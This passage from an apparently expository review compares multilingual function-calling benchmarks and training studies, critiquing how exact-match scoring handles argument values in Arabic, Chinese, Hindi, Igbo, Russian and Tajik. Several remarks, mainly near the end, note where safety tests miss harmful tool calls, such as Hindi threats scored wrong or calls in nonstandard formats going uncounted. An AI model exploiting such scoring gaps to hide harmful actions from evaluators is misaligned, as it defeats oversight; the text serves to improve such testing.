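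Kubrak and colleagues also don't state which language the accepted answers were in when the definitions were in Arabic. This could affect the results considerably because they use the Berkeley benchmark's exact-match scoring. If they had translated the names in the definitions but not in the answers, a model that used the Arabic names would have failed every task that needed a call, and scores with Arabic definitions would have been close to zero. The scatter plot shows no such drop, so they either kept the names in English or also translated them in the accepted answers.

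Argument values are more of a problem, because a model that writes "نيويورك" in a weather task gets no credit if the accepted value is "New York". An Arabic description with Arabic examples makes the model more likely to write the Arabic form, so the scorer would mark more answers wrong when both the request and the definition are in Arabic. These extra errors would look like a compounding penalty from using Arabic in both. Accepting only Arabic values would move the problem to English requests with Arabic definitions.

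The pattern across task types is consistent with this explanation. If 10 percent of calls contained a correct value in the wrong language, tasks with one call would lose 10 percent of their successes, and tasks with three calls would lose 27 percent. Tasks with parallel calls had some of the largest drops. But these tasks are also harder, so a real weakness in Arabic could produce the same pattern.

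Some evidence suggests a real weakness. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a technical report on a set of Arabic AI models, describes models that learned to call tools in English or Arabic and could then do so in the other language, but filled in arguments less accurately there, especially for tools they had not seen before. The five models in the Saudi benchmark probably learned tool use mostly in English, so they may have had the same difficulty.

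Kubrak and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching may misjudge Arabic values and suggest comparing them by meaning. Even scoring the function name, the argument fields and the values separately would help. If Arabic definitions lowered only the score for values, the tester would know to check the accepted answers first.

Translation errors could also have lowered the scores, since the team used machine translation with minimal human review. Without context, a machine translator could easily render the account type `current` as "الحالي" ("present") instead of "جاري", the term Arab banks use. Sadouk and Gadi avoid such errors in *ArabFuncBench* by writing the requests, tool descriptions and argument values in Arabic from the start. But because the benchmark exists only in Arabic, it can't be used to measure how much Arabic definitions lower accuracy compared with English ones.

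### Fully translated tools in European languages

In European languages, translating the tools seems to do much less harm. *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on buying football tickets in English, Spanish, French, Italian, German and Portuguese. Typically, the user wants a ticket to their team's cheapest match in a particular city. The agent has five functions, which look up the user, list matches, buy a ticket, show past league tables and find the day of the week for a date. The researchers translated the requests, function names and descriptions by hand, and adapted the setting so that Italian users support Serie A clubs and German users follow the Bundesliga.

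Each language has 170 requests. About 15 percent of them have no valid solution, and for those the agent should not buy anything. The scorer checks the bookings at the end and ignores the wording of the calls. Each model tries every request three times, and the score for a request is the share of successful attempts, cubed. An agent that succeeds twice therefore gets about 30 out of 100.

| Model | English | Spanish | French | Italian | German | Portuguese |
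|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 93 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 88 | 91 | 90 | 85 | 88 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 68 | 75 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85 | 54 | 76 | 48 | 59 | 60 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40 | 55 | 51 | 56 | 55 | 56 |
| Average of all 25 models | 42 | 43 | 44 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

On average, the models did about as well with Spanish, French, German and Portuguese tools as with English ones, but individual models varied a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 37 points in Italian, while Qwen3 32B gained 16. GPT-5 scored nearly the same in every language, and its five-point drop in Portuguese could be due to chance.

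These scores don't show the effect of the tools alone, because Almeida and colleagues never combined, for example, an Italian request with English functions. Gemini may have misunderstood the Italian requests, or it may have understood them and struggled with the Italian functions. Models could also have done worse with translated tools but better for some other reason, so that the two effects canceled out in the averages. The team gave every league an equivalent schedule, which makes the languages easier to compare overall but doesn't separate the effect of the request from that of the tool.

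Still, fully localized tools evidently don't have to cause losses like those Kubrak and colleagues found in Arabic. People translated Ticket-Bench's tools, and the names of clubs and cities match between the requests and the program's data. The scorer also accepts any sequence of calls that ends with the right ticket. Models have probably seen far more code and documentation in these languages than in Arabic, and the Latin script may help too. An Arabic version of Ticket-Bench would show how much of the loss in Arabic remains with careful translation and scoring by outcome.

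### Renaming tools within English

If the Arabic definitions did have new function names, some of the penalty may have come from the renaming. Several teams have renamed tools without changing the language. In *Hammer* (2024), Lin, Wen and colleagues replaced function and parameter names with random strings but kept the descriptions, which contained everything the model needed. xLAM-1B, a small model trained for tool use, became much less accurate. Their own model, which had been trained on random names, lost far less accuracy. Training can therefore reduce at least some of a model's reliance on names.

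How well a model uses tools without meaningful names also depends on the tools' descriptions. In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) gave agents database tools with uninformative argument names and functions named `func_` plus a number. In one set of about 1,250 specialised tools, each with a detailed description, completion rates fell by only about 3%. In two other sets, with more generic tools for jobs such as filtering and sorting, they fell to nearly zero, though even the best agents had completed only 15% and 17% of those tasks with the original names.

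Recent models still depend on function names to choose tools. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) changed one part of the correct tool's definition at a time in about 1,000 tasks. In one example, it renamed `send_email` to `msg_dispatch` but kept the description, "Send an email to a recipient". GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong or nonexistent tool in 3.9 percent of tasks with the original definitions, 9.1 percent with reworded descriptions and 19.6 percent with new function names. For Kimi K3, the figures were 4.9, 10.1 and 26.7 percent. Extended reasoning, which was off for both models, might have reduced the errors.

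For renamed argument fields, Qi and colleagues count wrong arguments as well as wrong tools, so those results aren't directly comparable with the ones above. But for two smaller models, they publish enough detail to calculate the overall error rate the same way for every change. The table gives this rate, which is the percentage of tasks in which the model chose the wrong tool or gave it wrong arguments.

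| What changed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 29 |
| Description | 41 | 38 |
| Argument fields | 46 | 43 |
| Function name | 57 | 54 |
| All three | 60 | 57 |

Renaming the function hurt performance most, and changing everything else as well added only three points. To find out why, Qi and colleagues removed the list of tools and asked models ten times which tool they would call. The models often gave the same name each time. The researchers then gave them an equivalent tool with a different name and a reworded description. Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly in 18 percent of cases where its habit of giving one name had been weakest and 79 percent where it had been strongest. When the tool had the model's usual name for it, the error rate was about 5 percent regardless of how strong the habit was. Models probably have especially strong habits for common tools such as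 `send_email`, which many safety tests use.

Models can choose tools more accurately when the tools have names the models would suggest themselves. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) showed models the description of each tool and field, asked them to suggest names, and used the names they suggested most consistently. On 105 test cases, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 68.6 percent of the time with its preferred names and 58.1 percent with the originals. GPT-4.1 mini improved by about four percentage points, and the larger Llama 3.3 70B did not improve.

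These experiments may not predict what happens when a tester translates a name. Qi and colleagues chose replacements that shared no main words with the originals, and `msg_dispatch` is vaguer than `send_email`. They also renamed only the correct tool, while the other tools kept their usual names. In a fully localized test, every name changes, and `paise_bhejen` is as clear to a Hindi speaker as `transfer_money` is to an English speaker. However, translation also changes the language of the name, whereas `msg_dispatch` is still English.

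A different experiment found that function names matter little if they remain clear. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) offered five models several tools that could all do the same job and recorded which one they called. With three tools to choose from, less common function names had a statistically clear effect in only 6 of 29 comparisons, compared with 23 of 28 for changes to the argument fields. Li and colleagues used names that real developers had chosen, and they measured preference rather than accuracy, so their results don't contradict those of Qi and colleagues.

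The important thing about a field's name was whether it suggested the right kind of value. When two email tools differed only in the field for the recipient, models chose the one with `receiver` instead of `to` in 35–51 percent of trials, close to an even split. They chose the one with `recipient_id` in only 1–10 percent, apparently because the name suggested an ID number rather than an email address. Giving both fields the same description removed the difference. A translator could make a similar mistake by, for example, translating "account" with a word that usually means a username. A clear description of each field would probably reduce the problem.

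Descriptions present a similar problem for the Arabic results. Qi and colleagues more than doubled GPT-6.1 Sol's errors just by rewording descriptions in English, though some of their versions were needlessly technical. Machine translation also rewords descriptions, so some of the drop in score with Arabic definitions may have nothing to do with Arabic. A tester could estimate how much by translating the Arabic definitions back into English and running the English requests with them. Any drop from the original English score would come from rewording or mistranslation. Because the second translation adds errors of its own, that drop would be a rough upper limit on how much of the Arabic drop comes from the translation rather than the language.

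## Chinese, Hindi and Igbo requests sent to English tools

The simplest way to avoid the problems of translated definitions is to leave the tools in English and translate only the request. *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam et al., 2026) tested this setup with requests in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a major language of Nigeria. In Chinese and Hindi, models usually chose the right tool but often filled in its arguments in the user's language, which the benchmark marked wrong because it accepted only English values. Whether those calls would also have failed outside the benchmark depends on the tool.

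### How the benchmark works

Luo and colleagues took the tasks for the MLCL benchmark from the "multiple" part of version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard. Each task has one request and several functions to choose from. There is no conversation and no live tool, so a model that writes a bad value never gets an error message that could prompt it to try again.

Each request exists in three versions. A question about the weather might look like this in the Chinese part of the test:

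| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| English | What will the weather be like in New York for the next 7 days? |
| Fully translated | 纽约未来7天的天气怎么样？ |
| Partly translated | New York未来7天的天气怎么样？ |

GPT-5 translated the requests, and team members who speak the three languages checked the results. For the partly translated version, the team gave GPT-5 the values from the accepted answer and told it to leave those words in English. GPT-5 also produced paraphrased copies of the requests and copies with synonyms swapped in.

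The 13 models were GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, DeepSeek V3.2, two sizes of Llama 3.1, five of Qwen3 and two of Granite 4. All of them date from 2024 or 2025.

### One call through the scorer

In the weather task, the accepted answer is `get_weather` with `location: "New York"` and `days: 7`. Suppose a model reads the fully translated request and calls `get_weather` with `location: "纽约"` and `days: 7`. The function name, both argument fields and the number of days are correct, but the scorer marks the whole call wrong because "纽约" doesn't match "New York".

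Luo and colleagues also sort the failures into eight categories to separate such calls from misunderstandings. The table lists the categories from most to least serious, with invented examples.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | A missing bracket makes the call unreadable |
| Function-level error | The model calls `get_forecast`, or leaves out `location` |
| Not in English, wrong value | "伦敦" (London) |
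| Not in English, related but inexact | "美国" (United States) |
| Not in English, same meaning | "纽约" (New York) |
| In English, wrong value | "London" |
| In English, related but inexact | "United States" |
| In English, same meaning | "NYC", if the accepted answers don't include it |

The paper's main argument depends on the label for "纽约" (New York), because that label identifies models that understood the request and failed only on the language. But the appendix defines it in almost the same words as the label for "美国" (United States), as a value that doesn't precisely match the intended meaning, so it is hard to know how strictly the paper separated the two.

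### Right tool, wrong language

Luo and colleagues report the mix of errors rather than overall accuracy, so their results show more about why calls failed than how often. Fully translated requests led to many more failures than English requests. In Chinese and Hindi, most of the additional failures were value language mismatches, in which the values were in the wrong language but usually had the right meaning. These mismatches were most common in Chinese, followed by Hindi and then Igbo.

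The models differed in how much they misunderstood and in how well they followed an instruction to write values in English.

| Models | Fully translated requests | With an instruction to use English values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, mini and nano | Mostly mismatches, few misunderstandings | Far fewer mismatches |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Mostly mismatches in Chinese and Hindi | Fewer mismatches, but many remain |
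| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Mismatches and misunderstandings | The 70B model follows it much better |
| Qwen3, five sizes | Often keeps the user's own words | Mixed results |
| Granite 4, tiny and small | The larger model is worse in Chinese and better in Igbo | Little improvement |

Bigger models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 nano did nearly as well as GPT-5, and Qwen3 30B did worse than Qwen3 14B. Luo and colleagues attribute the 30B model's lower score to its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each word, but they didn't test this explanation. By that measure, the 30B model is arguably the smaller of the two.

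Some errors were unrelated to language. Llama 3.1 70B wrote whole numbers where the accepted answers had decimals, so it scored slightly lower than the 8B model on partly translated requests. The team ruled out a bug in its own parsing code but could not explain the error.

The standard prompt has no instruction to write values in English. Unless the tool's description includes one, a model that writes "纽约" (New York) is breaking an unstated rule. The English definitions are a hint, but a Chinese-speaking programmer might also guess wrong. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily make fewer of these errors.

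The scorer is strict in English as well. When GPT-5 paraphrased the English requests or replaced words with synonyms, errors rose substantially, because models copied the new wording into their calls and it no longer matched the accepted answer. Rewording made little difference to fully translated Chinese requests, since many of those calls had already failed because of the language and rewording them could not add to the error count.

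### Why partly translated requests do better

Leaving the argument values in English removed many of the mismatches. For several models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, these partly translated requests led to fewer errors than fully translated ones, and sometimes to as few errors as English requests or fewer. This is mostly because a model can copy the expected value straight from the request, such as "New York" from "New York未来7天的天气怎么样？".

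Luo and colleagues conclude that many models understand Chinese or Hindi requests about as reliably as English ones when the values are left in English. This may be true, but the partly translated requests also help the model, because their English words come from the accepted answer and stand out from the surrounding Chinese. "New York" doesn't stand out this way in an all-English request. This help could hide some misunderstanding of the Chinese, and it could explain why a mixed-language request sometimes beats an English one. Leaving a few irrelevant words in English as well would show how much it matters that the answer stands out.

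The method doesn't remove every mismatch. If the accepted value is "A" and the request mentions "Company A", GPT-5 keeps only the "A" in English, and the model may then pass the whole phrase in Chinese. GPT-5 may also replace the preserved English words when it paraphrases a partly translated request, because the team did not instruct it to keep them.

People who speak two languages do mix them, but they don't deliberately keep in English the words that the correct tool call contains. In "please आशा को पैसे भेज दो" (please send Asha money), the only English word is "please", which the tool doesn't need, and the name is still in Devanagari. Research on this kind of mixing, called code-switching, has mostly tested question answering. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) covers 16 language pairs and reports an average drop of about 11%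 when questions are code-switched, with smaller losses where the mixing is denser. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that cues in the prompt helped inconsistently and sometimes did harm, while fine-tuning on mixed text recovered part of the lost accuracy. Neither result concerns tools, but they suggest that mixing languages is no advantage in itself, and that MLCL's mixed requests did well because of which words stayed in English.

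Mixing languages among the tools may also cause errors. In one experiment in *SEATauBench* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, agents completed 68 percent of tasks on the first attempt when every tool definition was in English, and 55 percent when the definitions were in five languages. Most of the drop came when the first three tools were translated into Thai, and adding Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese made little further difference. The cause could be the mixture, the Thai, or that agents needed those three tools often.

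### Why Igbo is different

In Igbo, models copied fewer words from the request and misunderstood it more often. Luo and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to reuse words from a language they saw little of in training. They write at one point that mismatches made up most of the extra errors in all three languages, but later describe mismatches in Igbo as rare.

Spelling may be another reason. Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, and its writers often keep foreign names and technical terms in their English form. If GPT-5's Igbo translation left "New York" unchanged, a model could copy it and be correct, as in a partly translated Chinese request. Rerunning the Hindi requests in Latin letters could test this. If mismatches became rare in Hindi too, the alphabet would be a better explanation than the amount of training data.

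The misunderstandings are easier to believe because similar ones occur elsewhere. *An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (2026) covers systems in which one model plans and others carry out the plan. In languages with fewer resources, a larger share of the planning failures involves identifying the wrong person, thing or operation.

Safety testers need to treat the two kinds of error differently. If a Chinese-speaking thief's transfer fails because the agent wrote the payee's name in Chinese characters, the tester can still see the attempted theft in the log. If the agent misreads an Igbo request and harmlessly looks up the account balance instead, even a very lenient scorer would find no attempt in the log. Only a benign control in Igbo would reveal that the agent often misreads such requests.

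### Three remedies and their limits

Luo and colleagues tried three ways to prevent mismatches without retraining the models. The first added the sentence "IMPORTANT: Pass all parameter values in English" to the system prompt. The second had the model translate the request into English before calling a tool. The third let the model make its call from the original request and then had it translate the values.

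All three methods reduced mismatches in Chinese and Hindi. The instruction worked least consistently and left many mismatches. Both kinds of translation removed more, and translating the request first generally worked better than translating the values afterwards, because the model could see the whole sentence. In the grandson's request, for example, the name "आशा" (Asha) is also the Hindi word for "hope". A model translating the full sentence can tell that it refers to a person, but a model that gets only the value may well translate it as "Hope" and enter that as the recipient of the 50,000 rupees.

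None of the remedies brought errors down to the English level, mainly because translation changes the wording. One original task mentions a "queen-size bed". Many languages have no exact equivalent, so Luo and colleagues accepted translations that meant "a large bed". A model that translates this back into English will probably write "large bed", and the scorer will mark it wrong. The team knew that models could not be expected to recover the original phrase, but still counted such cases as failures.

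When the model first translates the request into English, it makes the tool call without seeing any Chinese. Any accuracy still missing compared with the original English request must have been lost in translation, either into Chinese or back again. The remaining gap is therefore less worrying than it looks, because someone who writes in Chinese to begin with has no original English wording to recover. Paraphrased English requests would be a fairer comparison, since they also change the words but keep the meaning.

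In Igbo, the remedies helped little and sometimes increased errors. There were few mismatches to prevent, and the same model did the translating and the tool calling. A model that misunderstands an Igbo request will probably also mistranslate it.

Having the agent translate the request into English first works best for accuracy but is a poor choice for a safety test, because the agent then decides whether to refuse while looking at English, and the test no longer measures how it responds to Hindi. A later experiment used this step deliberately with harmful web searches. Translating values afterwards avoids the problem, because the model has already chosen to make the call while working from the Hindi request. The instruction also suits a safety test if the tester includes the same sentence in the English runs, though it isn't reliable for models such as Granite 4.

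### When a tool should not get English

MLCL treats every value in a language other than English as an error. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation and call it a common convention that they don't necessarily recommend. The convention is reasonable for a weather service that lists cities in English, but wrong for many other arguments.

A person's name should be in whatever script the records use, as the Telugu and Hindi parts of the 2025 international test showed. A search for a noodle shop in Chengdu will probably find more in Chinese. The body of a message should be in a language the recipient reads, which may not be the language of the request.

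This matters particularly in tests of harmful behaviour, because an exact-match scorer that expects English can give the more harmful agent a lower harm score. Suppose someone asks an agent in Hindi to text a threat to an elderly woman who reads only Hindi. An agent that follows the instruction to write values in English sends her a text she can't read. If the agent ignores that instruction and writes the threat in Hindi, it frightens her, but the scorer marks its call wrong.

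Nobody seems to have counted how often real tools require English. *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) describes 3,571 real APIs from 40 countries, which would be a good place to start. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) also studies values in the wrong language, but it starts from the opposite default, in which a value taken from the user's request stays in the user's language unless the API needs another one.

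### MASSIVE-Agents and the opposite rule

*MASSIVE-Agents* (Kulkarni, Mazzia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Amazon, converts voice assistant requests in 52 languages into 47,020 function-calling tasks. The function names and argument fields are in English in every run, and the descriptions and instructions are also in English in the main runs. The model must copy the argument values word for word from the request, in the user's language, and a translated value is marked wrong.

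The two benchmarks therefore score the same call differently. If a Chinese speaker asks about the weather in "纽约", MLCL accepts only "New York" and MASSIVE-Agents accepts only "纽约". A model that always translates values into English would do well on MLCL and badly on MASSIVE-Agents, whether or not it could identify what a particular tool needs.

Kulkarni and colleagues tested 21 non-reasoning models, mostly on a smaller set with about 190 tasks per language. Amazon's own Nova Premier had the highest average, 34.05 percent. It scored highest in English (57.37 percent) and lowest in Amharic (6.81 percent). The researchers also report how often each model chose the right function, regardless of whether its arguments were correct. The table compares Nova Premier with the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percent.

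| Language | Nova Premier, right function | Nova Premier, whole call right | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, right function | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whole call right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92 | 57 | 89 | 54 |
| Hindi | 87 | 57 | 94 | 21 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 85 | 38 | 88 | 23 |
| Amharic | 53 | 7 | 83 | 23 |

Dividing the whole-call score by the function score gives the share of calls with the right function that were entirely correct. For Claude, this was 60 percent in English and 22 percent in Hindi, even though it chose the right function slightly more often in Hindi. It evidently understood what the user wanted in most of the Hindi requests. It may have translated values into English, which would have earned it credit on MLCL, but this is a guess because Kulkarni and colleagues don't separate mismatches from other wrong values.

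Nova Premier's failure in Amharic has a different source. It chose the right function only about half the time, and only 13 percent of the calls to the right function were entirely correct. Claude did no worse on whole calls in Amharic than in Hindi, so the fall from 57.37 to 6.81 percent partly reflects a weakness of Nova Premier. Its nearly identical scores in Hindi and English are not directly comparable, because after the team filtered out poor-quality data, the Hindi tasks covered only 39 of the 55 functions, while the English tasks covered all of them.

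Even the English scores are low because the copying rule is strict. For "set an alarm for nine am this week", the accepted time is "nine am", so a model that writes "9:00" fails. As with MLCL, the standard prompt doesn't state the rule about values. Kulkarni and colleagues also tried a custom prompt that states the rule, gives a worked example and bans extra comments more firmly. With it, Nova Pro's average rose from 24 to 43 percent, but Claude's score in Hindi rose only from 21 to 22 percent. Much of the improvement in other models probably came from better formatting, since some had been adding explanations that made their output unreadable to the scorer.

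Claude did better on Hindi requests when the researchers translated the function descriptions into Hindi and left the instructions in English. It got 38 of the 185 Hindi calls right with English descriptions, and translating them raised its accuracy by 45 percent, to about 55 correct calls. Nova Pro also tended to improve with translated descriptions, unlike most models in the Saudi benchmark, but smaller models often got worse. Llama 3.1 8B lost 73 percent of its accuracy on Japanese requests when both the instructions and the descriptions were in Japanese.

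Hindi descriptions may have encouraged Claude to write Hindi values, as Arabic descriptions may have encouraged Arabic values in the Saudi benchmark, but in MASSIVE-Agents the Hindi values are correct. A tester could test this explanation by keeping the description in English and adding a note to each argument field, such as "city name, in the user's language" or "city name, in English".

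## Training models to keep identifiers in English and translate values

MLCL accepts only English values and MASSIVE-Agents accepts only the user's own words, but a real tool may need one argument in English and another in Spanish. Several teams have written rules that depend on the kind of value and trained models on calls that follow them. Nearly all of these rules keep function names and argument fields in English. The training usually makes calls in the other language more accurate, but it also gets the model used to one mixture of languages, which could cause problems in a safety test that mixes them differently.

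### A rule for each kind of value

In August 2026, Chauhan and colleagues described a version of the Berkeley benchmark translated into Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Hindi. They never translate function names, argument fields, descriptions or the entries in allowed-value lists. They do translate values that come from the user, such as the text of a reminder. Named entities, such as cities, stay as they are unless they have a local form that suits the tool.

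Suppose a shop owner types "Envía un mensaje urgente a los clientes de Nueva York el 15 de marzo de 2027: 'Mañana cerramos'" (send an urgent message to the New York customers on 15 March 2027: "We're closed tomorrow"). Under the rule, the call would contain these values.

| Argument field | Kind of value | English version | Spanish version |
|---|---|---|---|
| `priority` | Fixed option | "urgent" | "urgent" |
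| `city` | Named entity | "New York" | "New York" |
| `message` | User's text | "We're closed tomorrow" | "Mañana cerramos" |
| `date` | Date | "2027-03-15" | "2027-03-15" |

Only the message changes. MLCL would also require the message to be in English, so customers would get a text in a language the owner didn't choose. MASSIVE-Agents would require "urgente" and "Nueva York", which the program might not recognise.

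City names are the hardest case, and the team doesn't treat them consistently. The translation prompt includes instructions to keep city names in English and to transliterate named entities. In one of the paper's examples, "París" is the correct flight destination and "Paris" is a mismatch. The same example has "mañana" (tomorrow) as the correct date, although calendar dates stay in their standard format. A tester who adopts the rule will have to settle such cases by checking what each tool accepts.

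### What the cleaning changed

When Chauhan and colleagues first ran models on the benchmark, it marked some valid calls as wrong. Some tasks had several valid solutions but only one accepted answer. Some conversations were missing results from earlier calls that the model needed for the next one. The team made the scorer compare free text by meaning, added the missing results and removed six turns that were too ambiguous to fix (a turn is one user message and the calls it requires).

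The cleaned set has 5,048 turns. Cleaning raised the share of calls marked correct by 4–7 percentage points without any change to the models. Telling the model in the prompt to preserve the user's language produced a similar gain, from 32 to 36 percent.

The team trained and tested models on only 832 turns, in which either the team had translated a value or an untrained model had put a value in the wrong language. The other five-sixths of the benchmark had no translated values to get wrong. Choosing turns partly because a model failed on them also lowers the starting score, so the gains below probably overstate how much training would help with everyday requests.

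### Training methods and gains by language

The team trained Qwen2.5 models, mostly the 14-billion-parameter version, on Spanish examples only. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate correct calls. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own calls and a reward formula scores them. The team tried two forms of reinforcement learning, PPO, which learns from one attempt at each request, and GRPO, which compares eight attempts at the same request. The table shows the percentage of calls that were entirely correct, first after a similar amount of training for every method and then for the best version saved during training.

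| Training | Similar amount of training | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40 | 67 |
| PPO | 48 | 45 or 58 |
| GRPO | 51 | 55 or 67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO | 54 | 61 |

The paper gives two figures each for the best versions of PPO and GRPO without explaining the difference, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. But every method helped, and fine-tuning the model to imitate examples did about as well as the more complicated methods when the researchers stopped training at the right point. However, the best fine-tuned model solved 62 percent of a set of English maths problems, down from 71 percent before training, while GRPO left that score almost unchanged.

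The team tested whether the Spanish-trained models also kept identifiers in English and translated values when working in other languages, using tools that mostly did not appear in training. This table gives the percentage of turns in which the model chose the right tool and fields and wrote the values in the expected language, even if their meaning was wrong.

| Language | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
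|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 46 | 54 or 74 | 70 or 71 |
| Italian | 39 | 57 | 56 |
| French | 42 | 63 | 60 |
| Dutch | 55 | 53 | 57 |

Results in Italian and French improved by 17 to 21 points without any training in either language. Results in Dutch changed by only about two points in either direction, which could be chance. The gains may have been larger in Italian and French because they are closely related to Spanish. The team reports no results for Hindi, the only language in the study that doesn't use the Latin script, so it is unknown whether Spanish training would help there.

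GRPO had the most effect on the values the rule says to translate. Free text in the right language rose from 49 to 81 percent, while fixed options rose from 92 to 94 percent.

Chauhan and colleagues conclude that language mismatches become the dominant remaining problem after GRPO, but they counted the wrong calls, dividing those that had the right language and some other error by all failed calls. Their figures for Spanish allow a better estimate. Before training, 91 percent of turns had the right tool and fields, and 52 percent also had the right language. Mismatches therefore account for 39 of the 68 percentage points lost to failure, or 58 percent. After GRPO, they account for 17 of 49 points, or 36 percent. Training evidently fixed many of the language errors, and most of the remaining failures had other causes.

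### An earlier version of the rule

The idea goes back at least to December 2024, when Chen, Hsu and colleagues used a similar rule to make Traditional Chinese training data in *Enhancing Function-Calling Capabilities in LLMs*. They told a language model to leave the tool definitions untranslated and to translate argument values only where using Chinese was "reasonable". They left the model to interpret that word, whereas Chauhan tries to specify what to translate in a much longer prompt.

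Chen and colleagues added about 19,000 of these examples to the training data for Breeze-7B, a model designed for Traditional Chinese. The data already included 110,000 English tool-calling examples. On a Chinese translation of the Berkeley benchmark, accuracy rose from 52.4 to 61.6 percent with the tool definitions in their own section of the prompt, and from 50.8 to 58.6 percent with them in the system prompt. The model had scored about 84 percent in English before the addition, so the Chinese examples closed roughly a quarter of the gap. The researchers didn't try translating the definitions as well, so the result shows that Chinese examples help, but not that this is the best way to translate them.

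*Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools* (2025) follows the same convention for Bulgarian. Its 10,035 training conversations are in Bulgarian, but most of the tool definitions are in English because developers usually write them that way.

### Whether training in the user's language closes the gap

Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) from the Qatar Computing Research Institute tested this more directly in *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*. They translated the requests and argument values in two English datasets, Glaive and xLAM, into Arabic, but kept function names, argument fields and identifiers in English. The tool descriptions in their examples are also mainly in English. They then trained one copy of Fanar, an Arabic-focused model with 9 billion parameters, on the English data and another on the Arabic data. The table gives the percentage of entirely correct calls when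 the requests were in Arabic.

| Test | Trained in English | Trained in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Glaive | 69 | 78 |
| xLAM | 61 | 75 |
| Eight new tools, such as a news search | 45 | 77 |
| A new tool for questions about Islam | 14 | 36 |

On Glaive and xLAM, both copies chose the right tool at least 97 percent of the time, so they differed almost entirely in the values. The team examined a sample of calls with the right function but wrong values. For Arabic requests, 24 of 33 such errors by the English-trained copy were values in the wrong language, compared with 13 of 29 for the Arabic-trained copy. Arabic training also caused the opposite mistake, with the Arabic-trained copy giving a value in the wrong language in 9 of 26 sampled errors on English requests.

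Training on both languages avoided this trade-off. A second pair of models was built on a version of Fanar that could already follow instructions. Adding Arabic data to the English data narrowed the gap between English and Arabic requests from 24 to 11 points on xLAM and from 20 to 14 on Glaive. Accuracy in English stayed the same or rose slightly. None of the 16 English errors sampled from the bilingual model was in the wrong language.

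Experiments with other languages support the same conclusion. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained five small models on many combinations of languages, keeping API names and fields in English and translating values where appropriate. Compared with English-only training, adding training data in the test language raised accuracy on API calls by a median of about 9 points, while adding data in a different language raised it by about 3.

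### The Russian benchmark

One result, from *RFCB* (Ionov and Malykh, 2026), seems to show the gap reversing. Ionov and Malykh made a Russian version of the Berkeley benchmark. They translated the requests, text values and tool descriptions, but left function names, argument fields, fixed options, dates and IDs unchanged. In the terms used earlier, this is a test with localized descriptions. Five professional linguists corrected the machine translation. The scorer accepts a name in either language if the tool could, so both "Тейлор Свифт" and "Taylor Swift" are correct.

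After GRPO training, Qwen3 8B scored 6.5 points higher in Russian than in English, but only on multi-turn conversations. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | English before | Russian before | English after | Russian after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 91.2 | 66.6 | 91.3 | 68.3 |
| Conversation | 5.5 | 4.8 | 28.9 | 35.4 |

On single requests, the model still scored 23 points lower in Russian than in English, a gap hardly smaller than before training. In conversations it scored higher in Russian, but more than half of that advantage came from one of the four conversation types, in which a tool the model needs is missing at first. It completed 45.5 percent of those tasks in Russian and 30.5 percent in English. On the other three types, the average difference was under four points.

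Differences in scoring probably explain part of the contrast. For single requests, the scorer compares text values with accepted answers, which are usually in dictionary form. Russian words change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so a model that copies a word from the request may copy the wrong form. Wrong text values were among GPT-4.1's most common errors in Russian. For conversations, the scorer checks the calls' effects, such as whether a file moved. In the conversation that Ionov and Malykh print, the Russian request gives the file and folder names in English, so the model can copy them exactly.

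The Russian result also provides little evidence about training in the user's language, because Ionov and Malykh don't specify the language of the training tasks or whether they kept those tasks separate from the test. They didn't test Russian requests with English descriptions either, so it's unclear whether the Russian descriptions lowered accuracy, as Arabic definitions did in the Saudi benchmark, or raised it.

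### Side effects that matter for safety

The newest of these projects, *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues, October 2026), adapted a small model to Tajik by training it first on Tajik web pages and then on tool calls in Tajik and English. It kept the entire tool definition in English. The share of correct calls rose from 20.7 to 64.1 percent for Tajik requests and stayed at about 77 percent for English ones. Some of the remaining 13-point gap may come from the scorer, which requires English values even when the Tajik request has a city name in Cyrillic.

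Between the two stages of training, the model scored zero in both languages. It had mostly stopped using the special format it originally used for tool calls. When the researchers rescored an early version from this stage with a parser that accepts other formats, 35 percent of its English calls were correct. A safety test that counts only calls in the standard format would record no harmful calls from such a model, even if the model writes them in another format.

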